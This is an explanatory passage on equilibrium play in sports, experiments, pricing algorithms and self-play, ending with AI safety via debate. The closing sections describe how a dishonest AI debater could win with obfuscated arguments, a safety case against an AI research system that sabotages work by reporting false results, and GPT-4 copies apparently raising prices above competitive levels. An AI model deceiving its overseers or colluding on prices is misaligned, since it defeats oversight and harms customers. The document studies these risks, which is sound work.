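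Combining the data from all the players makes deviations easier to detect. If every receiver in the tennis example guessed left half the time instead of two thirds, servers would win 68.5% of points on the left and 61% on the right. Walker and Wooders calculate that their combined test would detect this 58% of the time. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the calculation for receivers who guess left 60% of the time, and the same test detected the deviation only 8.5% of the time. That is only slightly more often than the 5% of the time that a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm.

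Such a receiver isn't very exploitable, though. If he guesses left 60% of the time, a server who always serves left wins 66.4% of points instead of 65%. The early tennis data therefore can't be used to distinguish perfect receivers from receivers who could lose one extra point in 70 to a server who had noticed their bias.

Palacios-Huerta's combined tests had more statistical power. If goalkeepers had chosen each side equally often, the test for kickers would have rejected equal success rates with probability 0.70. If kickers had chosen each side equally often, the test for goalkeepers would have rejected equal success rates with probability 0.92. However, both cases assume large deviations from the true frequencies.

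*Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* makes a related criticism. Its broader set of men's, women's and junior matches passed all of Walker and Wooders's tests, but the paper argues that the test of equal win rates may lack power. It also suggests that a player's serve may depend on her earlier serves, on how well those worked, or on how long the match has lasted.

### Nearly half a million serves

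Gauriot and colleagues obtained records from Hawk-Eye, the camera system that tracks the ball at major tournaments. After cleaning the data, they had 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches played between 2005 and 2009. They found that in a sample with thousands of short point games, Walker and Wooders's method rejects the hypothesis of equal win rates even when it is true.

Gauriot and colleagues' own test adds a small random element to the result of each point game. Points come in whole numbers, so without this element the false-alarm rate would not be exactly 5%. The test can therefore give different results on the same data, so they ran it 10,000 times and counted how often it rejected equal win rates.

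| | First serves | Second serves |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.01% of runs | 2.58% of runs |
| Women | 44.73% of runs | 16.01% of runs |

On O'Neill's laboratory data, every run rejected equality, although his subjects made only 5,250 choices.

The results for men agree closely with minimax, but those for women depend on the receiver's ranking. Gauriot and colleagues were far from rejecting equal win rates on first serves when the receiver was at or above the median rank of 17th in the world, but decisively rejected equal win rates when she ranked lower. They suggest that a man who guesses badly against very fast serves doesn't stay highly ranked for long, whereas a woman can make up for it in the rallies that follow.

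With 7,000 point games of 30 serves each, the new test has an 85% chance of detecting receivers who guess left 65% of the time instead of two thirds, an error that makes the server's win rates differ by only 0.75 percentage points. But this calculation assumes that every receiver errs in the same direction. If half guessed left too often and half too rarely, their errors would largely cancel in the combined test. A rough calculation suggests that the typical gap in win rates would then have to be 6 or 7 percentage points for the test to detect it as reliably. So the data nearly rule out a small error that male professionals share, but not moderate errors that differ from player to player.

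A newer study, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), does reject equilibrium among elite players. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues separated serves at the receiver's body from serves to the left and right, and looked at the server's chance of winning the whole service game. This chance differed between serving strategies. They also calculated a best response for each server and concluded that most elite servers could win significantly more often by using it. Gauriot and colleagues classed every serve as left or right, which makes no difference at equilibrium but could hide a weakness in serves at the body.

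Serves are not independent in the large sample either, because both men and women switch sides too often. The average correlation between one first serve and the next is −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women, although random serving would give an average of about −0.03 in samples this short. A player who serves equally often to each side and has a correlation of −0.15 repeats the previous side 42.5% of the time instead of 50%.

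Among men, better players switch serve direction less. In a regression by Gauriot and colleagues, when the world's top-ranked man faces a typical opponent, his odds of serving to the right are about 5% lower after a serve to the right than after one to the left. For the man ranked 128th, they are about 40% lower. Among women, the server's rank makes no detectable difference.

The habit may persist because it lowers a player's win rate only slightly. Suppose a server in the tennis example uses both sides equally often but repeats a side only 42.5% of the time. If the receiver knows this and always makes the best guess, the server's win rate is about one percentage point lower than it would be if her serves were independent.

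### Whether the skill carries over to the laboratory

Athletes who randomise well may have learned a general skill or only how to play one particular game. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, tested which by having professional footballers play two abstract games in a laboratory. One was O'Neill's card game, and the other gave each player two options, with payoffs based on the success rates of real penalties. They reported that the professionals played very close to minimax in both games, and concluded that the skill had transferred.

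Wooders analysed their data again in 2010 and disagreed. He found that professionals who chose a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to choose it too seldom in the second half. This brings a player's overall frequencies close to the equilibrium ones, but independent choices wouldn't show this pattern. Over 150 rounds, a player who chose the joker independently with probability 0.4 each time would have more than a one-in-four chance of missing 40% by more than four percentage points. If nearly all the players in a group come closer than that, they are probably keeping track of how often they have chosen each card.

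Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, repeated the experiment with students, professional bridge players, poker players and footballers. Poker requires randomisation, while bridge hardly uses it. The poker players came from the 2006 World Series of Poker, and 11 of them had won a major title. The footballers, 32 members of three American professional clubs, played O'Neill's game in their locker rooms.

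None of the four groups came close to minimax, and the poker players did no better than the students or the bridge players. Levitt and colleagues also had some poker players face a computer that began with the minimax strategy and then increasingly exploited any pattern it found. They told these players that the computer would take advantage of deviations from correct play, but the players' choices were still far from minimax.

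The two experiments differed a little. For instance, Levitt and colleagues used ordinary playing cards instead of coloured ones and had players swap roles halfway through. It's hard to see how such changes could destroy a general ability to randomise. A simpler explanation may be that the footballers didn't connect the card game with penalty kicks. When Levitt and colleagues asked what the game reminded them of, none mentioned penalty kicks, and many saw little connection even after the researchers suggested it.

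Poker players seem to randomise well at their own game. Levitt and colleagues cite a study of thousands of decisions in online two-player poker, which found that players earned equal payoffs from the options they mixed. A forecast that someone will mix at the right frequencies is therefore much more likely to be right for a game she has played for years than for a new one with the same mathematical structure.

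### Quantal response equilibrium

For inexperienced players, economists often replace minimax or Nash equilibrium with *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It applies the idea behind Regan's model of chess moves to all the players in a game at once. In the most common version, a player chooses action *a* with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b)),

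where the sum runs over all her actions *b*, and u(a) is the average payoff of *a* given how often the other players actually choose each of their own actions. The others follow the same formula, so one has to solve for everyone's probabilities together. The number λ measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose every action equally often, and as λ grows their choices approach a Nash equilibrium. The regularised training methods for poker and similar games approach the same kind of equilibrium when their magnet is uniform, with λ equal to 1/α.

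Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published an example in 2001. Two people play the following game once. Payoffs are in cents, with Row's listed first.

| | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Row chooses bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Row chooses top half the time. Her mixture has to make Column indifferent between left and right, so it depends only on Column's payoffs, and the 320 is Row's. If it were 80 instead, Row would still choose top half the time. The large payoff changes only Column's mixture, since Column must choose left just one eighth of the time to keep Row indifferent.

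With 80 in place of 320, Goeree and Holt's subjects chose top 48% of the time, in line with the theory. With 320, they chose top 96% of the time, and those in Column's role chose left 16% of the time, close to the equilibrium figure of 12.5%.

Quantal response equilibrium predicts the direction of this change. If Column chooses left more than one eighth of the time, top has a higher expected payoff than bottom, and Row chooses it more often. Solving the two equations gives these frequencies.

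| λ, per cent of payoff in the usual sense of one cent | Row chooses top | Column chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 45% |
| 0.03 | 85% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 15% |
| 1 | 52% | 13% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| Observed | 96% | 16% |

No value of λ brings Row above about 85%, so this version of the model explains much but not all of the shift. It also can't match both players at once, since the λ that fits Column best leaves Row near 70%.

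The people in Row's role weren't making a mistake. Because Column chose left 16% of the time, top earned 85 cents on average and bottom 74. The minimax strategy, which guarantees Row the highest possible average whatever Column does, would have earned them less. It has Row choose top only one eighth of the time, for an average of 75 cents. This strategy differs from the equilibrium one because the game is not zero-sum.

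Quantal response describes professional tennis less well. In the formula, a player chooses one option more often than another only if its expected payoff is higher. Yet the men in Gauriot and colleagues' data aimed 70% of their second serves from the right-hand side of the court to the right, and won 52.0% of those points compared with 52.5% when they served to the left. Such an uneven split between options with almost equal payoffs requires a very large λ, which makes the model's predictions nearly the same as those of Nash equilibrium. These figures pool many servers, so they are only a rough check.

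### Language models

A language model chooses its words by a formula with the same structure. It scores each possible next word and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Here 1/T corresponds to λ, but the scores come from training on text and other feedback, and may be unrelated to average payoffs in the game.

Suppose a model plays second in O'Neill's game and, at a temperature of 1, follows the minimax strategy, playing the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores produce the joker 57% of the time and each number card 14% of the time. An opponent who always plays the joker then wins 57% of rounds instead of 40%. At a temperature of zero, the model plays the joker every time and that opponent wins every round. A test of whether a model mixes correctly therefore applies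 only to the temperature used in the test.

Whether a language model's choices are independent also depends on the set-up. If each round is a new conversation with the same wording, the choices are independent, whatever their frequencies. If the rounds share one conversation, the model's earlier choices are part of its input and can influence the next one, so it could switch too often, as people do.

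Researchers who can read a model's probabilities directly don't need thousands of rounds to measure how often it makes each choice. The probabilities are less useful if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the reasoning may already have determined which card it plays. The randomness is then in which reasoning the model produces, so researchers have to sample many answers. If the model can run code, it can also compute the equilibrium and use a random number generator to choose. Good results would then show that it can solve the game, but not that it can choose with the right frequencies without the generator.

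## Games where the players' interests are not opposed

In a two-player zero-sum game, an ε-equilibrium keeps payoffs within ε of the game's value only because one player's gain is always the other's loss. When players can gain or lose together, a game can have several equilibria with very different payoffs. Even when ε is a fraction of a percent, an ε-equilibrium can also allow outcomes very different from those of any exact equilibrium.

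### A thousand rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma 1,000 times, choosing in each round to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Defecting in the last round is better whatever the other player does, so perfect players defect then. Nothing they do in round 999 can change that, so they also defect in round 999, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each finishes with 1,000 points, although both could have had 3,000 by always cooperating.

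Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A player facing this strategy can do no better than to pick a round to start defecting and keep defecting afterwards.

| First defection | Her total | Gain over always cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1,000 | 3,002 | 2 |
| Round 999 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Round 998 | 2,998 | −2 |
| Round 500 | 2,002 | −998 |
| Round 1 | 1,004 | −1,996 |

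Suppose two players in a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma cooperate, and each threatens to defect for the rest of the game if the other defects. A player who deviates can gain at most 2 points in total, or 0.002 a round, so cooperation throughout is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.002. The players average 3 points a round, whereas every exact equilibrium gives them 1. They could also agree to cooperate for only the first 500 rounds, under the same threat, and average 2. Again, neither could gain more than 2 points in total by deviating. If we know only that both players are within 0.002 a round of their best responses, their average could be anywhere from 1 to 3.

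In a 1980 article, republished in 2009 as *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, Roy Radner considered cartels among firms that are satisfied with getting close to their best responses. If the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, a cartel can survive for any given length of time. If there are many firms and the industry is short-lived, all the approximate equilibria are close to the competitive one.

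Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002) point out in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* that the gain from defecting may look small only when measured from the start of the game. In round 1,000, a player who cooperates gets 3 points when she could get 5. If every decision must come within ε of the best result available from that point on, and ε is less than 1 point, players who don't randomise must defect throughout. Radner also considered judging each decision by the average payoff over the remaining rounds. With a tolerance of 0.01 points a round, players could then cooperate until about 200 rounds remain, since the 2-point gain from defecting averages 0.01 points a round over 200 rounds.

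Which version fits depends on the player. A program that learns only from its total score may never detect a difference of 2 points in 3,000, but a person who knows this is the last round will almost certainly notice it.

### Players with limited memory

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman explained cooperation by limiting the players' memory, without assuming that anyone settles for less than the best available payoff. Each player is an automaton with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the player's move, and the opponent's move determines the next state.

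An automaton needs only two states to cooperate until the other player defects, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It needs 1,000 states to cooperate for 999 rounds and then defect, because it has to count the rounds. If both players have fewer than 1,000 states, neither can carry out the one profitable deviation in the table, so cooperating throughout is an exact equilibrium.

Neyman's theorem also covers players who have enough states to count the rounds. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates it: for any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both players have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives them payoffs within 1/k of those from mutual cooperation. In equilibria of this kind, the players have to reproduce long patterns of moves, which leaves them too few states to count the rounds. The theorem doesn't specify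 how large *T* must be, so it may not apply to a game of 1,000 rounds. If the number of states grows exponentially with *T* at a high enough rate, the equilibria are the same as for players with unlimited memory.

Constant defection remains an equilibrium at every memory size, since a strategy that always defects needs only one state. Limited memory therefore makes cooperation possible for players who maximise their payoffs, but the model doesn't predict that they will cooperate.

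Limited memory hurts a player less in zero-sum games. In matching pennies, for example, a player with *n* states can repeat a random sequence of *n* moves. Neyman reports that Elchanan Ben-Porath proved an opponent can't gain much against her over a very long game unless the opponent's memory is exponentially larger than hers.

### Chess players and the centipede game

People who play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in experiments usually cooperate to some extent. They may not have worked out the backward induction, or they may have worked it out but expect others not to follow it. Two groups of economists tried to separate these explanations by testing chess players, who have practice thinking ahead.

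*Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) used the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. The total payoff doubles with every pass. The paper's payoffs are shown below.

| Decision | Who decides | First player's payoff if the game stops here | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Second | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | First | $16 | $4 |
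| 4 | Second | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | First | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Second | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

At the sixth decision, the second player would get $128 by stopping and $64 by continuing, so they would stop. Expecting this, the first player would stop at the fifth decision and take $64 instead of $32. The same reasoning applies at every earlier decision, so backward induction predicts that the first player will stop at once and take $4.

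Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% of chess players stopped the centipede game at once, including all 26 grandmasters who had the chance. Only about 5% of ordinary subjects had done so in an earlier experiment. When students played against chess players in the laboratory, the results also moved toward the prediction that players stop at once.

Levitt and colleagues got almost the opposite result. They recruited 206 players at two American tournaments in 2008 and paired them anonymously. Only 3.9% of first players stopped on their first move, and none of the 16 grandmasters did.

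The same people also played race to 100, a zero-sum game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. Nearly 60% of the chess players found this solution. In the centipede game, none of the players who solved the race perfectly had stopped at once. They passed about 84% of the time, almost exactly as often as players who showed no skill at the race. The skill was also fragile, and play changed considerably when players could add any number from 1 to 10, which made the totals to aim for 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89.

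Passing can be a good move even for a player who cares only about her own money. If the first player passes and her opponent stops, she gets $2 instead of $4. If he passes too, she can stop at her next turn and take $16. She should therefore pass if she thinks that more than one opponent in seven will pass. A grandmaster's best move depends on what he expects other grandmasters to do, so both groups of grandmasters may have played well.

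If different expectations are the explanation, it's unclear why the two groups had them. The players in the later study didn't know who their opponents were, but Levitt and colleagues think they probably assumed they were facing other chess players. In race to 100, a player doesn't need to guess about the opponent, because the winning strategy works against anyone.

### Equilibria that don't fit together

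Learned players can fail to coordinate because each follows a different equilibrium. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example in which two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In one self-play run, a program learns always to choose *a*. In another run with a different random seed, it learns always to choose *b*. Each version scores 1 when paired with a copy of itself, but the two versions score 0 together.

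MacQueen and Wright define a strategy's *vulnerability* as the most its payoff can drop when it plays with new partners instead of those it trained with. Here the vulnerability is 1, the maximum possible. Mismatches become more likely with more conventions. If there were ten actions instead of two and each run settled on one at random, two runs would match one time in ten.

Players can learn incompatible equilibria even when they don't share interests. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, each gets 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority get ½ each and the third player loses 1. The payoffs always add up to zero, and "everyone chooses 0" and "everyone chooses 1" are both equilibria. A player who has learned to choose 0 loses 1 in every round against two opponents who have learned to choose 1. An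 equilibrium strategy can't fail this way in a two-player zero-sum game.

More self-play wouldn't teach a program which convention its future opponents follow. Ge and colleagues asked when a player in a symmetric game can be sure of an equal share of the total payoff. They found that the opponents must all use the same strategy, that this strategy must not change too quickly, and that the player must learn about it by observation. If any of these conditions fails, there are games in which no method guarantees an equal share.

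The same problem appears in Diplomacy, a much larger game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. A player can seldom advance far without support from others. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from moves. DORA, a 2021 program, learned this version entirely by self-play. MacQueen and Wright report that it does well against copies of itself but poorly against agents that play like humans.

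Some of DORA's developers later trained another program, Diplodocus, with a penalty for moving too far from a model of human play. The penalty works like the pull in magnetic mirror descent, but toward a human-like strategy instead of a uniform one. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games. However, Ge and colleagues found simple games in which training of this general kind, which starts by imitating the opponents, still fell short of an equal share.

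### When self-play still generalises

In six-player no-limit hold'em, self-play produced a program that beat professionals, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation. They prove that self-play limits the learned strategies' vulnerability if the game is close to a sum of two-player constant-sum games and its equilibria remain equilibria in each of those two-player games.

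Three-player rock-paper-scissors meets both conditions exactly. All three players throw at the same time, and each gains a point for every opponent she beats and loses a point for every opponent who beats her. Her total is therefore the sum of her scores in two ordinary two-player games. If she picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, she averages 0 against each opponent whatever they do, even if they work together.

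The game Offense-Defense shows why the second condition is necessary. Player 0 can relax or defend, and players 1 and 2 can attack either player 0 or each other. An attacker takes 1 point from her target unless the target is defending or attacking back. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other, and everyone gets 0. If player 1 alone switched to attacking player 0, she would take a point from player 0 but lose one to player 2, so she has no reason to switch. But player 0 is safe only while the other two attack each other. If both switched to attacking player 0, neither would lose a point to the other, and player 0 would lose 2.

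If player 1 faced player 0 alone, she would gain 1 by attacking. The theorem uses this kind of gain to limit the damage. Let δ be the largest difference between any player's actual payoff and her payoff in the sum of two-player games. Let γ be the most anyone could gain by switching within one of the two-player games. With *n* players, the vulnerability of a strategy learned by low-regret self-play is at most

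(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

In Offense-Defense, δ is 0 and γ is 1, so the limit is 2, exactly what player 0 can lose.

Poker with three or more players isn't a sum of two-player games, but the part of it that competent players reach might be close to one. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a small card game in which one player has a bad card and two have good ones. The player with the bad card first decides whether to fold or call. If she calls, the other two each decide whether to fold or call, and she loses unless both fold. In a sum of two-player games, the effects of the two opponents' choices on her result would add up. Here her result changes only if both opponents fold, so the game can't be written as such a sum. But folding a good card is a dominated action, and once those folds are removed, the game is exactly a sum of two-player games.

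This step requires that learners stop using dominated actions. MacQueen and Wright say that all methods with no external regret do this, but the two friends who are late every day are a counterexample. The claim holds for some standard methods, including regret matching.

They tested the idea on three-player Leduc poker, using strategies from repeated runs of a faster version of CFR. Among these strategies, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which limits the loss to about 0.026. The limits were on average 2.5 times the largest loss they found when they mixed strategies from different runs, so that loss was typically around 0.01. δ and γ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which self-play is known to produce incompatible conventions.

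The Leduc result covers only opponents that learned in the same way, and two opponents trying to hurt the third player might do more damage. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that full-sized hold'em has the same structure, but the game is too large for them to check directly.

### Pricing algorithms

Sellers in the same market face something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They would all earn more if they all kept prices high, but each can earn more for a while by undercutting the others. The theory of repeated games allows both competitive and high prices, so researchers have run experiments to see which prices learners reach.

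People can take a long time to reach high prices. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), subjects acted as firms that chose how much to produce. They didn't know how profits depended on output, but after each round they saw every firm's output and profit. Within 50 rounds, output reached highly competitive levels. By round 100 it had started to fall, which raises prices, and it kept falling below the Nash equilibrium level to collusive levels.

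The best-known experiment with programs is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In its main version, two sellers repeatedly choose among 15 prices, and each sees only the two prices from the previous round. That makes 225 possible situations, and each program keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. After a round with profit π that leads to situation s′, it updates the estimate:

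Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + 0.95 × max over b of Q(s′, b)].

The number α sets how fast each program learns, and 0.95 is the weight on the next round's profits compared with this round's. The programs mostly choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate. Nobody tells them to cooperate, and they can communicate only through prices.

Each unit costs 1 to make. The equilibrium price of a single round is about 1.47, which earns each seller 0.22. The price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.92, which earns each seller 0.34. Over a wide range of settings, the programs' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the lower profit to the higher one.

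Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. Such a response can be enough to deter undercutting, because at a price of 1.92 the best one-round price cut gains a seller about 0.07, while one round at competitive profits afterwards costs it about 0.11.

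Critics object that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face rivals it hadn't trained with. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) tested programs against such rivals and found that collusion consistently broke down and prices returned to the one-round equilibrium. The programs had fitted their strategies too closely to their training partners, as DORA had. Collusion survived the change of partners when the programs had fewer strategies to choose from.

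The results also depend on how much the programs experiment. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) argues that prices may be high because the programs explore too little to discover that undercutting would be profitable. On this view, the programs have simply failed to learn a best response.

Language models can arrive at high prices without a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers. Prices rose well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and the models' written reasoning suggested that avoiding a price war was part of the reason. Small changes in the instructions substantially affected how high prices went. GPT-4 is now an old model, and this sensitivity to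 wording makes it hard to predict what prices a newer one would set.

Prices can also stay high without any threat of retaliation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proves this for markets where one seller uses a low-regret learner and the other then chooses a good pricing policy against it. Suppose one customer arrives each round, will pay at most 1, and buys from the cheaper of the two sellers, whose goods cost nothing to make. The other seller draws his price at random between 0.37 and 1, so that it exceeds any lower price *x* in that range with probability 0.37/x. The learner then earns about 0.37 a round at any price in the range. A slight change to the probabilities makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice, and it will settle there.

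The second seller undercuts the first in most rounds, and each earns about 0.37 on average. The customer pays 0.74 on average, although ordinary price competition would push the price close to zero. The second seller never reacts to the first. He could earn more for a while by always charging slightly less than the first seller, but her program would soon learn to undercut him.

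## Safety arguments that assume optimal play

Some AI safety arguments apply a theorem about ideal players to trained ones. People have argued this way that systems trained to debate each other will give honest answers, and that a system trained to pursue almost any goal will tend to seek power.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding answers that a judge approves of, which works badly once the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two systems against each other instead. Both see a question and give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge (a person or a weaker model) picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so the debaters can learn it by self-play. After training, either debater can answer questions without a debate.

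The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues accept that experiments have to show whether this is true in a given setting. They hope that, if it is, both debaters will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium.

Their mathematical support replaces the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, *H* can settle only questions it can answer itself. If one debater, Alice, may offer a piece of evidence, *H* can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If her opponent Bob may then reply, Alice wins when some statement of hers convinces *H* whatever he says. With more turns, she wins a perfectly played debate on question *q* when

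there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Backward induction determines whether this is true, with Alice maximising and Bob minimising. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, has this form. The number of turns is polynomial in the length of the question. For each of these problems, there is therefore a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer if both sides debate perfectly.

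Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't do the whole count. The answer is 6, but Alice claims 7. She must state how many primes are in each half of the range, Bob disputes one half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until one number is left.

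| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | Her claims for the two halves | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her two numbers have to add up to her previous claim, so at least one of them is false in every round. If she had said 6 and told the truth throughout, Bob would have had nothing false to dispute. Each round halves the range, so 100 rounds are enough for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, and the judge still tests only one.

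### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob won because he knew the true counts. If he had picked a half at random each time, his probability of reaching the false claim would have been only 1/16. With 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, it would have been about one in 10³⁰. Finding the counts for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take about 10¹⁵ steps with the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite. The theorem ignores this computation because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

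A dishonest debater can exploit a problem that neither debater has the computing power to solve. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which *x* is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that *x* isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor of *x*. Bob knows that at least one of her claims about the intervals is false, but he can't tell which one to dispute.

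In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call such an argument *obfuscated*. They ran into the problem in 2020 when they tested debate with human debaters and judges, and they had no solution. The judge can't side with Bob whenever he insists there is a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say that about a correct argument too. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and Bob has time to check ten, he finds the mistake in 1% of debates. In the other 99%, the judge can't tell the debate from one about a sound argument.

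Obfuscation is a different problem from incomplete training. Honesty wins if Bob can use any strategy, but he can use only those he has the computing power to carry out. If none of these beats Alice's obfuscated argument, her dishonesty can be part of an exact equilibrium of the game they actually play. Training could then converge perfectly and still teach her to give false answers.

### Rules that limit the honest side's work

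One response is *doubly-efficient debate*, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. The debaters must write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, and an honest debater with limited computing power can then always win. But this argument may be extremely long. For example, someone defending a change to a large program would have to document why every part of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when an AI system's own version of a computation is short, the version people can judge may be too long for the system to produce.

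Prover-estimator debate keeps arguments short by giving Bob, the estimator, an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob only has to estimate the probability that each is true, not find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim to break down further and states whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. In the last round, human judgement settles one small claim. If Alice said "too low", her score is the claim's truth value (1 or 0) minus Bob's probability. If she said "too high", her score is Bob's probability minus the truth value.

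Suppose an argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater, Alice or Bob, knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a probability of 0.9. If Alice calls one of these probabilities too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average from obfuscation.

But Bob could give the same ten probabilities when all the subclaims are true. Each would be off by only 0.1, yet together they could imply that Alice's conclusion is certainly false. The protocol therefore makes each round worth more than the one before, so an honest Alice can win back later what she loses early. This works only if small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to too large a doubt about her conclusion.

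Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. When a conclusion needs all of its *n* subclaims, ρ is *n*. A conclusion that needs only a majority of them is more stable. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. The majority is lost if two of the eight are flawed. If two chosen at random are flawed, the conclusion always changes, though each of the eight has only a 1/4 chance of being flawed, so ρ is 4. It is still 4 if 800 of 1,200 studies support the drug.

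An honest Alice may lose with a correct argument if it is unstable, but Bob doesn't need stability to stop a dishonest Alice from winning. In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in how the original proof defined stability.

The theorem leaves very little margin for error. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps that must all hold, and Alice keeps splitting it in half, which gives ten levels and a ρ of 2. With *d* levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), here 1/2,048. To show that she answers more than 95% of questions correctly, it requires an approximate equilibrium in which neither player could gain more than about 0.000005 by changing strategy. The best network in the earlier comparison on abrupt dark Hex had an exploitability of 0.086, on a similar scale of payoffs. The theorem also requires that, for all but a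 few questions in a million, Alice has a stable argument she can fully defend. Bob's work is limited, but the limit grows with the inverse square of the margin, which here multiplies it by about 40 billion.

The proof works under these conditions. Debaters who don't meet them, such as those trained to a more ordinary level of accuracy, might still be honest, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

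### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the system by debate and runs it in an offline datacentre. The case depends on four claims.

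| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | A proof that feasible equilibrium strategies exist; slowing progress in training; evidence that the debaters aren't passing up better strategies | Nobody knows how to get reliable evidence of the last kind |
| At such an equilibrium, at most a small fraction of answers are wrong | A proof that the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments; tests of judges on questions with known answers | Judges' shared biases; no evidence yet of stability |
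| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training on the system's real work, with checks that updates are frequent enough | Doesn't work where a few errors could cause great harm |
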